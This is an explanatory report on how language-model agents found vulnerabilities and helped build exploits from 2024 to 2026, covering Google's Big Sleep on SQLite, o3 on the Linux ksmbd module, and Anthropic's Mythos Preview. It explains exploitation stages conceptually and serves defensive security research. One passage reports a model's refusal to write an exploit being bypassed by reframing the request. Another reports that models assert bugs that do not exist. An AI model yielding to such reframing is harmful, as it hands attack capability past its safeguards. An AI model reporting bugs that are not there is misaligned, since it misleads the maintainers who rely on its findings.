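# AI-Found Vulnerabilities and Human-Built Exploits, 2024 to 2026

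## From a software bug to a working attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make the software do something forbidden, such as open another user's files. To use the flaw, someone still has to write an exploit, which is a program or input that takes advantage of the vulnerability to achieve an attacker's goal, often to run their own code on the victim's machine. Turning a known vulnerability into a reliable exploit, which security researchers call weaponization, takes different skills from finding bugs.

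Between 2024 and 2026, large language models (AI systems trained on text and program code) took on a growing share of the work of finding vulnerabilities and building exploits, though not evenly. In many published cases, a model found the vulnerability and people did some or all of the work of turning it into an attack. The cases begin with a bug that a Google agent (a language model that can run tools and act on the results) found in the SQLite database engine in 2024. By autumn 2026, they include complete attacks on the Chrome browser. Judging what a model could or could not do in each case requires knowing the steps between finding a bug and having a working attack.

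### Getting to a confirmed bug

Practitioners divide the work in different ways. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes five phases, nearly all of them about discovery. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), which presents a system of agents working in parallel, divides only the later part, exploitation, into three stages that follow the habits of human experts. Combining the two and adding disclosure gives about eight steps: choosing a target, finding a bug, reproducing it, triaging it, gaining a primitive, joining bugs into a chain, making the result reliable, and disclosing it.

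Choosing a target means turning a large body of code into a ranked list of places worth searching. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had its restricted model Mythos Preview score every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants scored 1, and a file that parses raw data from the internet might score 5. Only the later steps show whether the ranking was any good. The scope of the search also matters a great deal. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tried Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a model wandered when told only to find vulnerabilities, and did better when given one class of flaw to look for in one function.

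The search takes that list and produces hypotheses, for example that a function may write past the end of its buffer or that a login check may let the wrong person in. The older automatic method is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and waits for a crash. A language model can instead read the code and reason about it, so it sometimes finds bugs that fuzzers have missed for years. The cost of finding a bug this way is hard to state fairly. Carlini and colleagues found their most serious bug in the OpenBSD operating system in a run that cost under $50, but that was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Models also produce hypotheses easily, and these are often wrong. Cloudflare found that a model asked for bugs will report them whether or not the code has any.

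Reproducing a suspected bug is the first real filter. This step turns a hypothesis into a proof of concept, an input that shows the bug exists, often only by crashing the program. For memory bugs, researchers can automate the check by running a special build of the program with a memory-error detector, which stops the program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. Such a test is called an oracle because it reports success or failure without relying on a person's opinion. With this oracle, Carlini and colleagues had encountered no false positives among their findings in FFmpeg, a widely used video library.

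Logic bugs are harder to confirm because a program that lets in the wrong user does not crash. Bajaj and colleagues collected more than 200 reports on about 25 web applications, each with a proof of concept that the agents had already run. A second round of agents discarded half, and the people who reviewed the rest still found many false alarms. Some of the flaws could be exploited only in the agents' own test set-up.

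Triage means deciding whether a reported bug is real, how severe it is and whether it is worth more work. A central question is whether an attacker can reach the bug, because the code that calls a flawed shared library may never pass hostile data to the flaw. Cloudflare checks this in a separate stage, which it considers the most important one. The usual check on triage is a second opinion. At Anthropic, outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity grade in 89% of them. Even an agreed grade can change once somebody tries to write the exploit. Carlini and colleagues give an example from FreeBSD, another operating system. From the source code, they might have assumed that a standard defence blocked a certain bug, and only the attempt to exploit it showed that the defence did not cover that spot.

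### Getting from a bug to an exploit

An attacker usually wants more than a crash, so the next step is to try to turn the reproduced bug into a primitive, a limited ability such as reading or writing memory that should be inaccessible. A common starting point is a use-after-free, a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. If the attacker can put other data into that memory before the program uses it again, the program will treat the attacker's data as its own.

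A machine can test whether somebody really has a primitive. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and divides exploitation into 16 capabilities on five tiers. The tiers run from reaching the faulty code, through causing a crash, gaining powers inside the engine and gaining powers outside it, to controlling the program. To check a claimed power to read memory, the test hides a random number in memory and asks the candidate exploit to return it. It repeats this with the memory arranged differently each time, so that a memorised address fails. Lee and Brumley created the tiers because earlier tests often counted a crash as a successful exploit. The word "exploited" in a headline can therefore refer to quite different tiers.

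The next step is to join bugs into an exploit chain. The attacker combines several primitives, each of which gets past one layer of protection, into an attack that runs from start to finish. The chain works if the attack reaches its goal, which in tests is often to read a secret "flag" stored where only a successful attacker could access it.

An exploit that works once may fail the next time because memory fills up differently from run to run and timing varies. Developers therefore test the attack repeatedly on fresh systems and adjust it until it nearly always works. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a real attacker may get only one attempt. The security firm Calif completed a Chrome exploit chain with AI help in May 2026. According to Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I*, the team then spent a couple more weeks, on and off,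 bringing its reliability close to 100%.

Disclosure is the last step, though many researchers go to it straight from triage. They report the bug to the software's maintainers, who should then patch it. The patch succeeds if the proof of concept no longer works on the new version. A bug is a zero-day while the software's maker doesn't know about it, and becomes an n-day once it is public or patched. An n-day can still be exploited on every machine that has not updated, and attackers can study the patch to find the bug. Anthropic's policy gives maintainers 90 days, plus a further 45, before it publishes details. Carlini and colleagues wrote that, in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found, partly because human reviewers checked the serious ones before reporting them.

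A bug report does not need to include an exploit. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has a guide for AI agents hunting bugs in its code. *Security for Agents* asks for a description of the harm, the steps that cause it and a harmless proof of concept. A team that only wants the bug fixed can stop there. People do the extra work of weaponizing a bug to settle how severe it is, win a prize, measure an AI model's abilities or attack someone.

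### Why one bug is often not enough

Developers of modern systems expect some bugs to remain, so they add mitigations, which are defences that make bugs harder to exploit without removing them. The clearest example is the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, devices and every other program.

Suppose a bug lets an ordinary user write a value anywhere in the kernel's memory. The attacker wants to change the record of who has administrator rights but doesn't know where it is, because Linux places its kernel at a random position each time the machine starts. This is called kernel address space layout randomization. With N equally likely positions, one blind guess succeeds with probability 1/N. A wrong guess will probably crash the machine, and the kernel will get a new random position when it restarts, so the attacker can't use the failed guess to narrow down the next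 one.

A second bug can change this if it lets the attacker read some of the kernel's memory and that memory contains an address. The attacker can then work out where the kernel sits and aim the write, though neither bug would be much use alone. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* notes that randomising the layout makes every information leak more valuable to an attacker. It classes randomisation as a statistical defence, which holds only until an attacker has learnt enough about the running system, unlike deterministic defences such as read-only memory. According to LWN, a Linux news site, choosing a random position was easy, but keeping the kernel from revealing it has been harder.

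On Linux, Mythos Preview succeeded with local attacks but not with remote ones. Carlini and colleagues count nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two, three or four vulnerabilities to gain full control from an ordinary user account. It also found many bugs that allowed forbidden writes from across a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. Some of the difference is probably because a program already running on a machine has more ways to probe the kernel than an attacker on the network. Unlike Linux, FreeBSD does not randomise its kernel's position in memory, and a single bug there was enough for the model to take over a server.

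Browsers add another kind of barrier, the sandbox, which confines a program so that taking it over does not give an attacker control of the machine. According to its guide for agents, Chromium splits the browser into separate processes and puts nearly all of them in sandboxes of differing strength. The renderer, which handles the contents of a web page, has one of the strongest. The processes for graphics and network traffic have weaker ones, and the central browser process has none. Inside the renderer, another sandbox around the JavaScript engine limits the memory that a page's code can access. A malicious page that exploits a bug in the engine is therefore still inside two nested sandboxes and needs a way out of each. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes a chain by the security company XBOW that used three bugs, one in the engine and one to escape each sandbox.

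Attackers can work faster where these layers are missing. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes an attack that Claude built in hours against Ladybird, a young browser with few such defences. Apple's Safari has three independent layers that would each have stopped the same attack. Results on lightly defended software are therefore a poor guide to how a model will do against a hardened browser.

The layers also allow different people, or different models, to supply different parts of an attack. Chromium lets a reporter simulate a renderer that an attacker has already taken over, so someone who finds a way out of the outer sandbox can report it without having the bug needed to take over the renderer.

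### Who does which step

News reports tend to use "AI hacking" for four different arrangements that provide very different evidence about a model. Under human direction, people choose targets, supply context, stop failed attempts and select results while a model does the technical work. In an autonomous run, nobody intervenes after the first instruction, but people have still built the harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks its output.

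| Arrangement | What the model does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Model finds, person exploits | Finds the vulnerability, perhaps with a proof of concept | Gain the primitives and build the exploit |
| Model finds, nobody exploits | Finds the vulnerability; may try to exploit it and fail | Check the bug and report it |
| Model writes the exploit under human direction | Does the technical work, including the exploit code | Choose, supply context, stop and select |
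| Autonomous run | Finds the bug and writes the exploit | Build the harness and give the first instruction |

XBOW's Chrome chain belongs in the third row. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that agents searched the code, tested ideas and wrote the first drafts of the exploit, while researchers chose the targets, challenged the results and decided which pieces to join. The FreeBSD exploit belongs in the fourth row because Carlini and colleagues state that no human took part in finding or exploiting the bug after the initial request. A project can also move between rows. In Carlini and colleagues' browser work, the model found its primitives and built a first exploit alone, and the researchers then worked with it to make the attack more severe.

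Other cases don't fit neatly into any row. Bajaj and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model than Mythos Preview, on a bug in the Linux kernel. The agent worked out the cause of the crash in several hours without help, then spent two days trying and failing to get past a kernel check that stopped its attack. A human expert found a way around the check, and the agent completed the remaining steps, again with advice on which techniques suited the bug. The expert went beyond directing the agent by supplying the decisive technical idea, but the agent carried out much of the exploitation, so a case like this has to be recorded step by step.

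Bajaj and colleagues conclude that complex bugs in a hardened Linux kernel still require human expertise at critical points. Humans may have built the exploits because models cannot do certain steps, or because the models of the day could not do them yet. Other leading models that Cloudflare ran through the same harness as Mythos Preview found a fair number of the same bugs but did not join them into an attack, which Mythos Preview could do. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 turned a vulnerability into an exploit only twice in hundreds of attempts and was not yet writing full exploit chains. Ticong reported in *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (2026) that by October 2026 Claude had built chains against Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux in controlled tests.

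The remaining explanation is choice and permission. Many teams never ask for an exploit because the maintainers do not need one. Access to the strongest models has also been restricted. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected partners, and Cheng and colleagues describe a verification programme that lets the company block suspicious requests while approved defenders continue working. A model may also refuse a request from someone who has access. Mythos Preview confirmed several serious memory bugs for Cloudflare and then refused to write a demonstration exploit, though it responded differently when the team reframed the request.

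These cases can all look alike to an outsider, who sees a model credited with the bug report and a person credited with the exploit, or no exploit at all. Telling them apart requires knowing whether anyone asked the model for an exploit, which model it was, how much access and time it had, and at which step it stopped.

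## 2024: Google's agent finds a bug in SQLite

Big Sleep, the Google agent that found the SQLite bug, grew out of an earlier project called Naptime. Researchers at Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, began work on Naptime in mid-2023, and Glazunov and Brand (2024) described it in June 2024. The name was a joke that the tool might one day let the researchers nap while it did their jobs.

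Earlier that year Meta had published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included small generated programs with memory bugs. Language models had done badly on it, but Glazunov and Brand thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with one input that would crash the program. It had no room to reason and no chance to try an input and adjust it when it failed, which is how human researchers work.

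### What Naptime added to the model

Naptime gave the model four tools. A code browser showed the source code of any function and where that function was used. A Python interpreter let the model do exact arithmetic and generate complicated inputs. The team compiled the target program with a memory-error detector, and a debugger let the model run the program, pause it at chosen points and see the values it was using. The model used the fourth tool, a reporter, to claim success or give up. A separate controller checked claims of success, typically by confirming that the program had crashed.

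Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would consider several hypotheses in one run. This turned out to be very inefficient, so they started separate runs and used the automatic check to identify the successful ones.

On tests of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 in Meta's paper. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 in one attempt and a perfect 1.00 in ten. On a harder set of memory-corruption tests, the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76 with twenty attempts. But some of the test programs in this harder set contained an easy crash that Meta had not intended, and the best score was 0.58 after Glazunov and Brand removed it.

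The buffer-overflow tests already required a little exploitation, because the model had to use the overflow to make the program print a score it could not otherwise reach. Naptime's original prompt did not mention this requirement. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it, the test score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72 with twenty attempts. A low exploitation score could therefore simply mean that the model had not been told to exploit anything.

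The puzzles used to test Naptime left out a large part of a researcher's job, which is finding the right place to look and understanding what an attacker could control. Such puzzles always contain a bug, and the way to reach it is always the same. Glazunov and Brand wrote that tools like Naptime still needed substantial progress before they would matter to researchers' daily work.

### Starting from a bug that somebody has already fixed

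Naptime became Big Sleep when Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, joined the project. In *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (2024), Google Project Zero announced the first vulnerability the agent had found in real software. The team had made the agent's job easier by narrowing it to variant analysis.

Variant analysis starts from a known bug, usually one that developers have just fixed, and looks for similar bugs that the fix missed. The same mistake may occur in several functions, or a patch may block only one of the ways to reach a flaw. Attackers were already looking for variants by hand. Exploits for variants of patched bugs kept appearing in real attacks, and fuzzing was evidently not finding those variants before attackers did.

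The team also thought variant analysis suited the models of the time because it starts with a concrete theory, that a previous bug probably has another like it nearby, whereas an open search of a large program starts with no idea of what is wrong or where. The programmer Willison (2024), who linked to the announcement on 1 November, identified this reasoning as a key insight.

People also did much of the first step, choosing a target. Earlier in the year, Team Atlanta, a competitor in an AI security contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, had found a minor bug in SQLite. Google's researchers picked SQLite to see whether their agent could find a more serious one. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial and documentation-only ones by hand. For each remaining change, they gave the agent the developers' description and the lines that had changed, and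 asked it to review the current code for related problems that might not have been fixed.

### How the agent reached the crash

In the successful run, the agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a large change to how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables, whose contents come from code instead of the database file. It guessed that the new code might mishandle some of the conditions in a query. To check, it adapted a test the developers had included with the change.

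The test would not run because it depended on a module missing from the team's build of SQLite. The agent worked this out from the error message, searched the source for virtual tables that the build included, chose one and wrote a new query that used it. After some more steps, the program crashed.

The agent had found a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for, and it was only loosely related to the change the agent had started from. Google Project Zero notes that this often happens to human researchers too. The agent's theory had been vague until the crash, but it then identified the value at fault, wrote a test for exactly that case and produced a root-cause analysis that the team considered almost ready to send to SQLite's developers. The crash check had been designed to confirm results, but here it also gave the agent evidence to reason from.

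SQLite numbers a table's columns from zero and uses the special value -1 for the row's own identifier. The bug was in a function that treated -1 as an ordinary column number. The function used the resulting negative number as a position in a small array, so it wrote to memory below the start of the array.

Finding a query that triggers this is harder. The team said that, even with the explanation, they would have needed to read much more of the code to find one. The model had evidently learnt a lot about SQLite in training, so the agent could take shortcuts, and in many runs it went straight to the relevant virtual table. A model would know less about private or obscure software, so the result may not carry over to it. Google Project Zero published highlights of one successful run, but not the number of failed runs or the cost.

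### Why fuzzing had missed it

Developers had fuzzed SQLite heavily for years, so the team looked into why nobody had found such a simple crash. The reason was partly configuration. OSS-Fuzz, Google's public fuzzing service, was testing a version of SQLite without the virtual table needed to trigger the crash. Another fuzzing setup contained an older copy of the function, without the bug. A third could have tested the same program the agent did, but few people seemed to use it.

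The team then tried to find the bug by fuzzing the right program with AFL, a well-known general-purpose fuzzer. They first checked that AFL's starting examples contained the necessary keywords. AFL had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours. The team tried to make the task easier, for example by adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary. They concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started with an example very close to the crashing query.

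AFL works by keeping inputs that reach new parts of the code and mutating them further. This helped little with the SQLite bug, probably because ordinary queries already run the faulty lines, which fail only on one special value.

The experiment is weaker evidence against fuzzing than it may seem. The 150 CPU-hours equal a little over six days on a single processor core, which is short for a fuzzing campaign. AFL is also poorly suited to database queries, since SQLite immediately rejects most randomly changed queries. The team acknowledged this second problem, called their results highly experimental, and said that a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective at finding vulnerabilities.

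### What people did with the crash

The agent tested a build with extra internal checks, which developers use to catch mistakes and leave out of the released program. One of these checks detected the impossible column number and stopped the program before the bad write. The agent's proof of concept therefore showed that the code was wrong, but not what an attacker could gain from it.

For that, the team had to examine a release build. In their tests, the write damaged a pointer (a stored memory address) that the program was about to use again, so they judged the bug "likely exploitable". They added that the effect would vary with the compiler and its settings. Elsewhere in the announcement, they called the bug simply "exploitable" and said they believed it was the first public example of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used software.

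Google reported the bug in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. The faulty code had not yet appeared in an official release, so no ordinary users were at risk.

Google Project Zero does not report a working exploit by the agent or anyone else. The agent's task was only to find related bugs and reproduce them. The case therefore belongs with those in which a model finds a bug and nobody exploits it. People chose the target, selected the changes and judged the severity. It is unknown whether Gemini 1.5 Pro could have turned the crash into an attack, or how long a person would have needed to do so.

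Without an exploit, there is some doubt about how serious the bug was. SQLite's developers argue on their page about vulnerability reports that an attacker who can run any database query can already disable the program, so a query that crashes it is not a new vulnerability. That argument has force for a bug that only causes crashes, but it is much weaker for one that lets the attacker run their own code. The team's analysis of the damaged pointer is the evidence that the 2024 bug was the more serious kind.

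### A second SQLite bug, and attackers nobody has named

In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite vulnerability, which Google said attackers already knew about. *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) reports that the agent found the flaw with the help of information from Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that, as far as the company knew, this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

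A Google spokesperson told The Record, in *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, that the company's threat intelligence group had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but could not tell which vulnerability it was. The group passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the bug. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, wrote that a person doing the same work would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand, knowing that an attack might come soon.

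Google was inconsistent about who found the flaw. Walker wrote that the agent discovered it, but in the official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), Google named the finder as Vlad Stolyarov of its Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Both versions could be fair, since people supplied clues about where to look and the agent identified the faulty code. But a count of "vulnerabilities found by AI" would not distinguish this case from the 2024 one, where the agent had only a list of recent changes to guide its search.

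Accounts of the bug's severity also differed. Coopersmith (2025), in *SQLite*, a message to a security mailing list, compared two descriptions of the bug. According to SQLite's developers, an attacker who could already run their own queries might make the program read past the end of an array. According to Google's technical report, a number too large for its storage space turned negative, and SQLite then used it as a position in an array for both reading and writing, which could let an attacker run code remotely. Google rated the bug "High" in that report, one level below the "critical" in Walker's announcement. SQLite's developers fixed it within two days of the report.

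Outsiders have had little chance to check Google's account of the attackers. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to share further technical details, and that it was unclear how the company knew an attack was coming. SecurityWeek also found no reports of any SQLite flaw being exploited in a real attack. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025 and does not mention the SQLite bug. The count includes only flaws exploited before a patch was available, so the omission is equally consistent with Google's claim that it stopped the attack in time and with the attackers never having been close to using the bug.

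If Google is right, the attackers found the flaw before Big Sleep did, and work on an exploit may have begun before any defender knew what the bug was. That reverses the usual order in this period. The attackers were probably people working largely without AI agents, since Joyce wrote in the same article that Google had not yet seen anything like an attack by an agent. Google has not said who the attackers were, whether they had a finished exploit, or who wrote it.

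### From single finds to a daily check

In August 2025 Google announced Big Sleep's first batch of 20 vulnerabilities in open-source software, including FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. According to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues in open source*, the agent found and reproduced each one on its own. A human expert then reviewed the findings before Google reported them, according to a Google statement reproduced by Slashdot.

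That review did not settle whether every bug was worth the maintainers' time. In October 2025 a public dispute broke out over a bug that Big Sleep had found in FFmpeg's code for an old video format. It's FOSS reports that the bug affected the first 10 to 20 frames of a *Star Wars* game from 1995. An attacker could make a new file in the old format, so the game's age matters less than whether programs that rely on FFmpeg would open such a file.

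Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes Big Sleep running every 24 hours on new changes to Chrome's code, alongside CodeMender, an agent that writes fixes. In May, this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. As in the SQLite experiment, Big Sleep starts from a recent change, but no one has to collect the changes by hand.

The routine use also allowed a better comparison with fuzzing than the 150-hour test had. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli on Chrome's V8 engine from April to September 2026. Fuzzilli is built specifically for JavaScript engines, and in 2024 the team had expected that kind of specialized fuzzer to do at least as well as their agent.

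Whether Big Sleep or Fuzzilli did better depends on which reports one counts. Big Sleep filed more bug reports overall, 441 to Fuzzilli's 316, but many of them concerned configuration problems with little effect on security. Among reports labelled as vulnerabilities, Fuzzilli led 178 to 95, but many of those were duplicates or needed no action. Groß therefore counted only vulnerabilities that led to at least one fix and were not duplicates or intended behaviour. On that measure, Big Sleep led 45 to 37.

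Groß calls this roughly a tie. Only 25% of the specific bugs overlapped, which Groß thinks is probably too low. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was about 60%. Even at that level, each method finds many bugs the other misses, and Groß recommends using both. The comparison does not show which method costs less per bug, because Google has done some work to make its fuzzing more efficient but no similar work on Big Sleep.

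In its work on V8, Big Sleep still stops at about the same point as in the 2024 run. It is instructed to review new code and write a proof of concept for any bug it finds. In a 2026 post about threats from attackers, Google likewise describes Big Sleep as detecting vulnerabilities and CodeMender as fixing them. Google's accounts of the agent's finds, from the first SQLite bug to those in V8, do not name any person or model that built an exploit for one.

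## 2025: a researcher and o3 find a bug in the Linux kernel

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan published *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, which describes how o3, then a new OpenAI model, found a vulnerability in the Linux kernel just by reading code. Heelan sent o3 source code and instructions through its ordinary API. Unlike Big Sleep, which could run SQLite and watch it crash, o3 had no tools or agent software, so it could only write a report.

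The code came from ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network using SMB, the protocol behind Windows shared folders. An attacker who takes over ksmbd remotely can run code in the kernel. But Linux does not turn ksmbd on by default, as the security firm Doyensec notes in *ksmbd vulnerability research* (2025), so most Linux machines are not exposed. Heelan had been searching ksmbd for bugs by hand, partly as a break from building tools around language models. When o3 came out, he decided to quickly test it on the bugs he had found.

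### What Heelan gave the model

For the test, Heelan chose a use-after-free in the way ksmbd handles Kerberos, a common system for logging in to networks. When a client that already has a session logs in again, ksmbd releases the record describing the user and relies on another function to supply a new one. If that function fails before doing so, later code can use the released record. Heelan considered the bug neither trivial nor terribly complicated, and thought he could explain it to a colleague in ten minutes. Following it from the arrival of a request requires reading about 3,300 lines of code.

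Heelan chose those lines for o3 by starting with the code for the login command and adding the functions it calls, the functions those call, and so on to a depth of three. He also included the code that receives requests and closes connections, so that o3 would have the code that sets up the data. He wanted a rule that an automated tool could apply to every command. But he relied on his knowledge of the bug when he picked the command that contained it and set the depth at three because this bug required it.

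He also told o3 to look for use-after-free bugs, and gave it a short explanation of ksmbd's design and its threat model, meaning who might attack it and how. The prompt urged the model to report nothing rather than a false bug. Heelan had not tested whether this helped, and compared writing the prompt to "saying a prayer". He ran the same request 100 times and read the reports.

### The results of 200 runs

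Given the 3,300 lines, o3 found the Kerberos bug in 8 of the 100 runs. It reported no bug in 66, and Heelan counted 28 false reports. He does not explain why these figures add up to 102, but an error of two would make little difference to the results. He ran the same test on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 3.5.

Heelan then gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands at once, about 12,000 lines. If that worked, a future tool could give the model whole files instead of preparing each command separately. The model found the Kerberos bug in only one of 100 runs. But while reading the other reports, Heelan found a use-after-free he had not known about, in the code that logs a user off. Willison (2025) notes that only one of the 100 runs found this bug.

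| Model | Code supplied | Runs that found the Kerberos bug | Other published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 | 66 runs found nothing; 28 false reports |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | about 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 | none |
| o3 | about 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 | 1 report of the unknown logoff bug |

Heelan described o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7 on this test, but the counts are too small to be very confident of that. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur about one time in five. The set-up may also have favoured o3. A commenter in *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, a Hacker News discussion of the post, suspected that Heelan had not given Claude a separate space to think before writing its report.

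### Why repetition moves the work to checking

A model that finds a bug in 8% of runs is more useful than it sounds, because a researcher can simply run it again. Suppose each run finds the bug with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, n must be large enough to bring that down to 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

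A 95% chance of catching a bug at least once takes 36 runs at a detection rate of 8%, and 299 at 1%. Heelan's 100 runs on the larger body of code had only about a 63% chance of catching a bug that o3 finds 1% of the time. If the true rate for the logoff bug is near 1%, he was a little lucky to see it, but a single hit can't establish the rate. o3 may also have missed other bugs in the code by chance, and more runs could catch those, though not bugs it can never find.

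The runs need no attention and can go in parallel, so even 299 of them are not much of an obstacle. The harder part is reading the reports. At the rates in the smaller test, 36 runs would produce about three correct reports and ten false ones. On the larger test, Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. He does not show how he calculated it, though two real bugs in 100 runs would give the same figure. If it means 50 false reports for every real one, and each takes half an hour to dismiss, an expert would spend 25 hours on false reports for each real bug. Extra runs make it more likely that at least one report is correct, but they also produce more reports to read.

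The person reading the reports also has to recognise the right one. One commenter on Hacker News pointed out that Heelan knew this code deeply and was well placed to sort the good reports from the bad. Many people who tried the same thing in 2025 were not well placed to do so. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a retrospective from April 2026, describes people asking a chatbot to find bugs in a file and write a report. This sometimes worked very well, but most of the reports were unusable, and they flooded the programmes that pay for bugs.

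Another commenter suggested having an agent test its own reports with the kernel's memory-error detector. That would suit the Kerberos bug, which does not depend on timing. But the detector can catch the logoff bug only if two operations happen to collide during the test, so a test that found no error would not show that the report was wrong.

By August 2025, a researcher who writes as noperator had narrowed down the candidates in another way. For the tool described in *slice*, noperator first used CodeQL, which searches source code for patterns, to list places where ksmbd might use memory after releasing it. CodeQL's built-in searches missed the Kerberos bug, but noperator's much looser search caught it, along with more than 1,700 other candidates. Limiting the number of function calls between the release and the later use cut the list to 217. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed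 the candidates that made no sense, leaving about nine for the full GPT-5 to study closely.

The tool found the Kerberos bug in all ten of noperator's runs, at an average cost of $3.35 per run. Only one run reported anything else, and noperator had not yet checked that finding. The detection rate rose from 8 in 100 to 10 in 10 within three months, but it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the newer model and how much from the preparation. Noperator also knew which bug the search had to find, and kept adjusting the search until it did. The result shows that software can do much of the first sorting for a known kind of bug, but it is weaker evidence of how many unknown bugs the same method would find.

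### One connection frees what another is using

The logoff bug, CVE-2025-37899, is harder to see than the Kerberos bug because no single sequence of steps goes wrong. SMB allows two network connections to share one login session, and ksmbd handles requests from different connections at the same time. If one connection logs off while the other is saving a file, ksmbd waits only for requests on the connection that is logging off to finish before it releases the user's record. Requests on the other connection may still need that record.

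If the save operation reads the record just after ksmbd has freed it, the result is a use-after-free that an attacker might be able to exploit. If it reads slightly later, after ksmbd has cleared the pointer to the record, the kernel crashes. o3's report covered both outcomes and concluded that the bug could let an attacker run code in the kernel, but o3 had not tested this.

As far as Heelan knew, this was the first public account of a language model finding a bug caused by concurrent use of a shared resource. The kernel's developers accepted the bug and fixed it, and NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the same flaw. The fix and the database entry are better evidence that the bug was real than o3's explanation.

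### A mistake in Heelan's own fix

Heelan also learned from the report that his fix for the Kerberos bug was inadequate. He had proposed clearing the pointer as soon as ksmbd released the record, so that later code would not try to use it. But the logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because another connection could use the record after ksmbd released it but before the pointer was cleared. The same could happen in the Kerberos code, even with his fix.

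Heelan had used shared sessions to reach an earlier ksmbd bug, but did not think of them when he wrote the fix. He went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos bug and found that some contained the same mistake and others did not. He concluded that, in theory, he would have done a better job with o3's help, but said there were so many false reports that he might not have read each one carefully enough to notice the better fix.

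The kernel did need a further fix, because clearing the pointer had left that gap open. NVD's *CVE-2025-37924 Detail* describes this as a separate vulnerability in the Kerberos code. OSV's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025), from a database of open-source software flaws, dates it to 20 May, 19 days after the official record of the original Kerberos bug.

This part of the experiment is probably a better example than the new bug of how o3 could help an expert. It depended on Heelan comparing two pieces of code and seeing what the report on one implied for the other. Some of the answer was already in the model's earlier output, but nobody had noticed it.

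### Nobody published an exploit

Heelan's post includes neither an exploit for the logoff bug nor a proof of concept that crashes the kernel. In the Hacker News discussion, he said he had not tried to exploit it. He thought it would be hard because the timing has to be precise, and said ksmbd had better bugs for the purpose. His own Kerberos bug looks like one of them. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-37778* (2025), as updated in August 2026, rates the Kerberos bug 9.8 out of 10, partly because an attacker does not have to win a race.

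Ratings of the logoff bug vary much more. Oracle's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) gives it a preliminary 4.7, on the assumption that an attack is difficult and can only crash the machine. EIP's *CVE-2025-37899*, from a site that tracks exploits, lists a score of 7.8, based on an easier attack that also exposes and alters data. Both scores are for an attacker who already has access to the machine, although Heelan describes the bug as remote. A working exploit would settle much of this disagreement.

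EIP lists three public exploits for the bug but classifies all three as write-ups. One is Heelan's page of prompts, and EIP's automatic summary of another describes a flaw in a different program. EIP also marks the bug as exploited in real attacks, citing a 9 October 2025 entry from the security company VulnCheck. The entry gives no attacker, victim or code, so it is weak evidence that a working exploit exists and does not show who might have written one.

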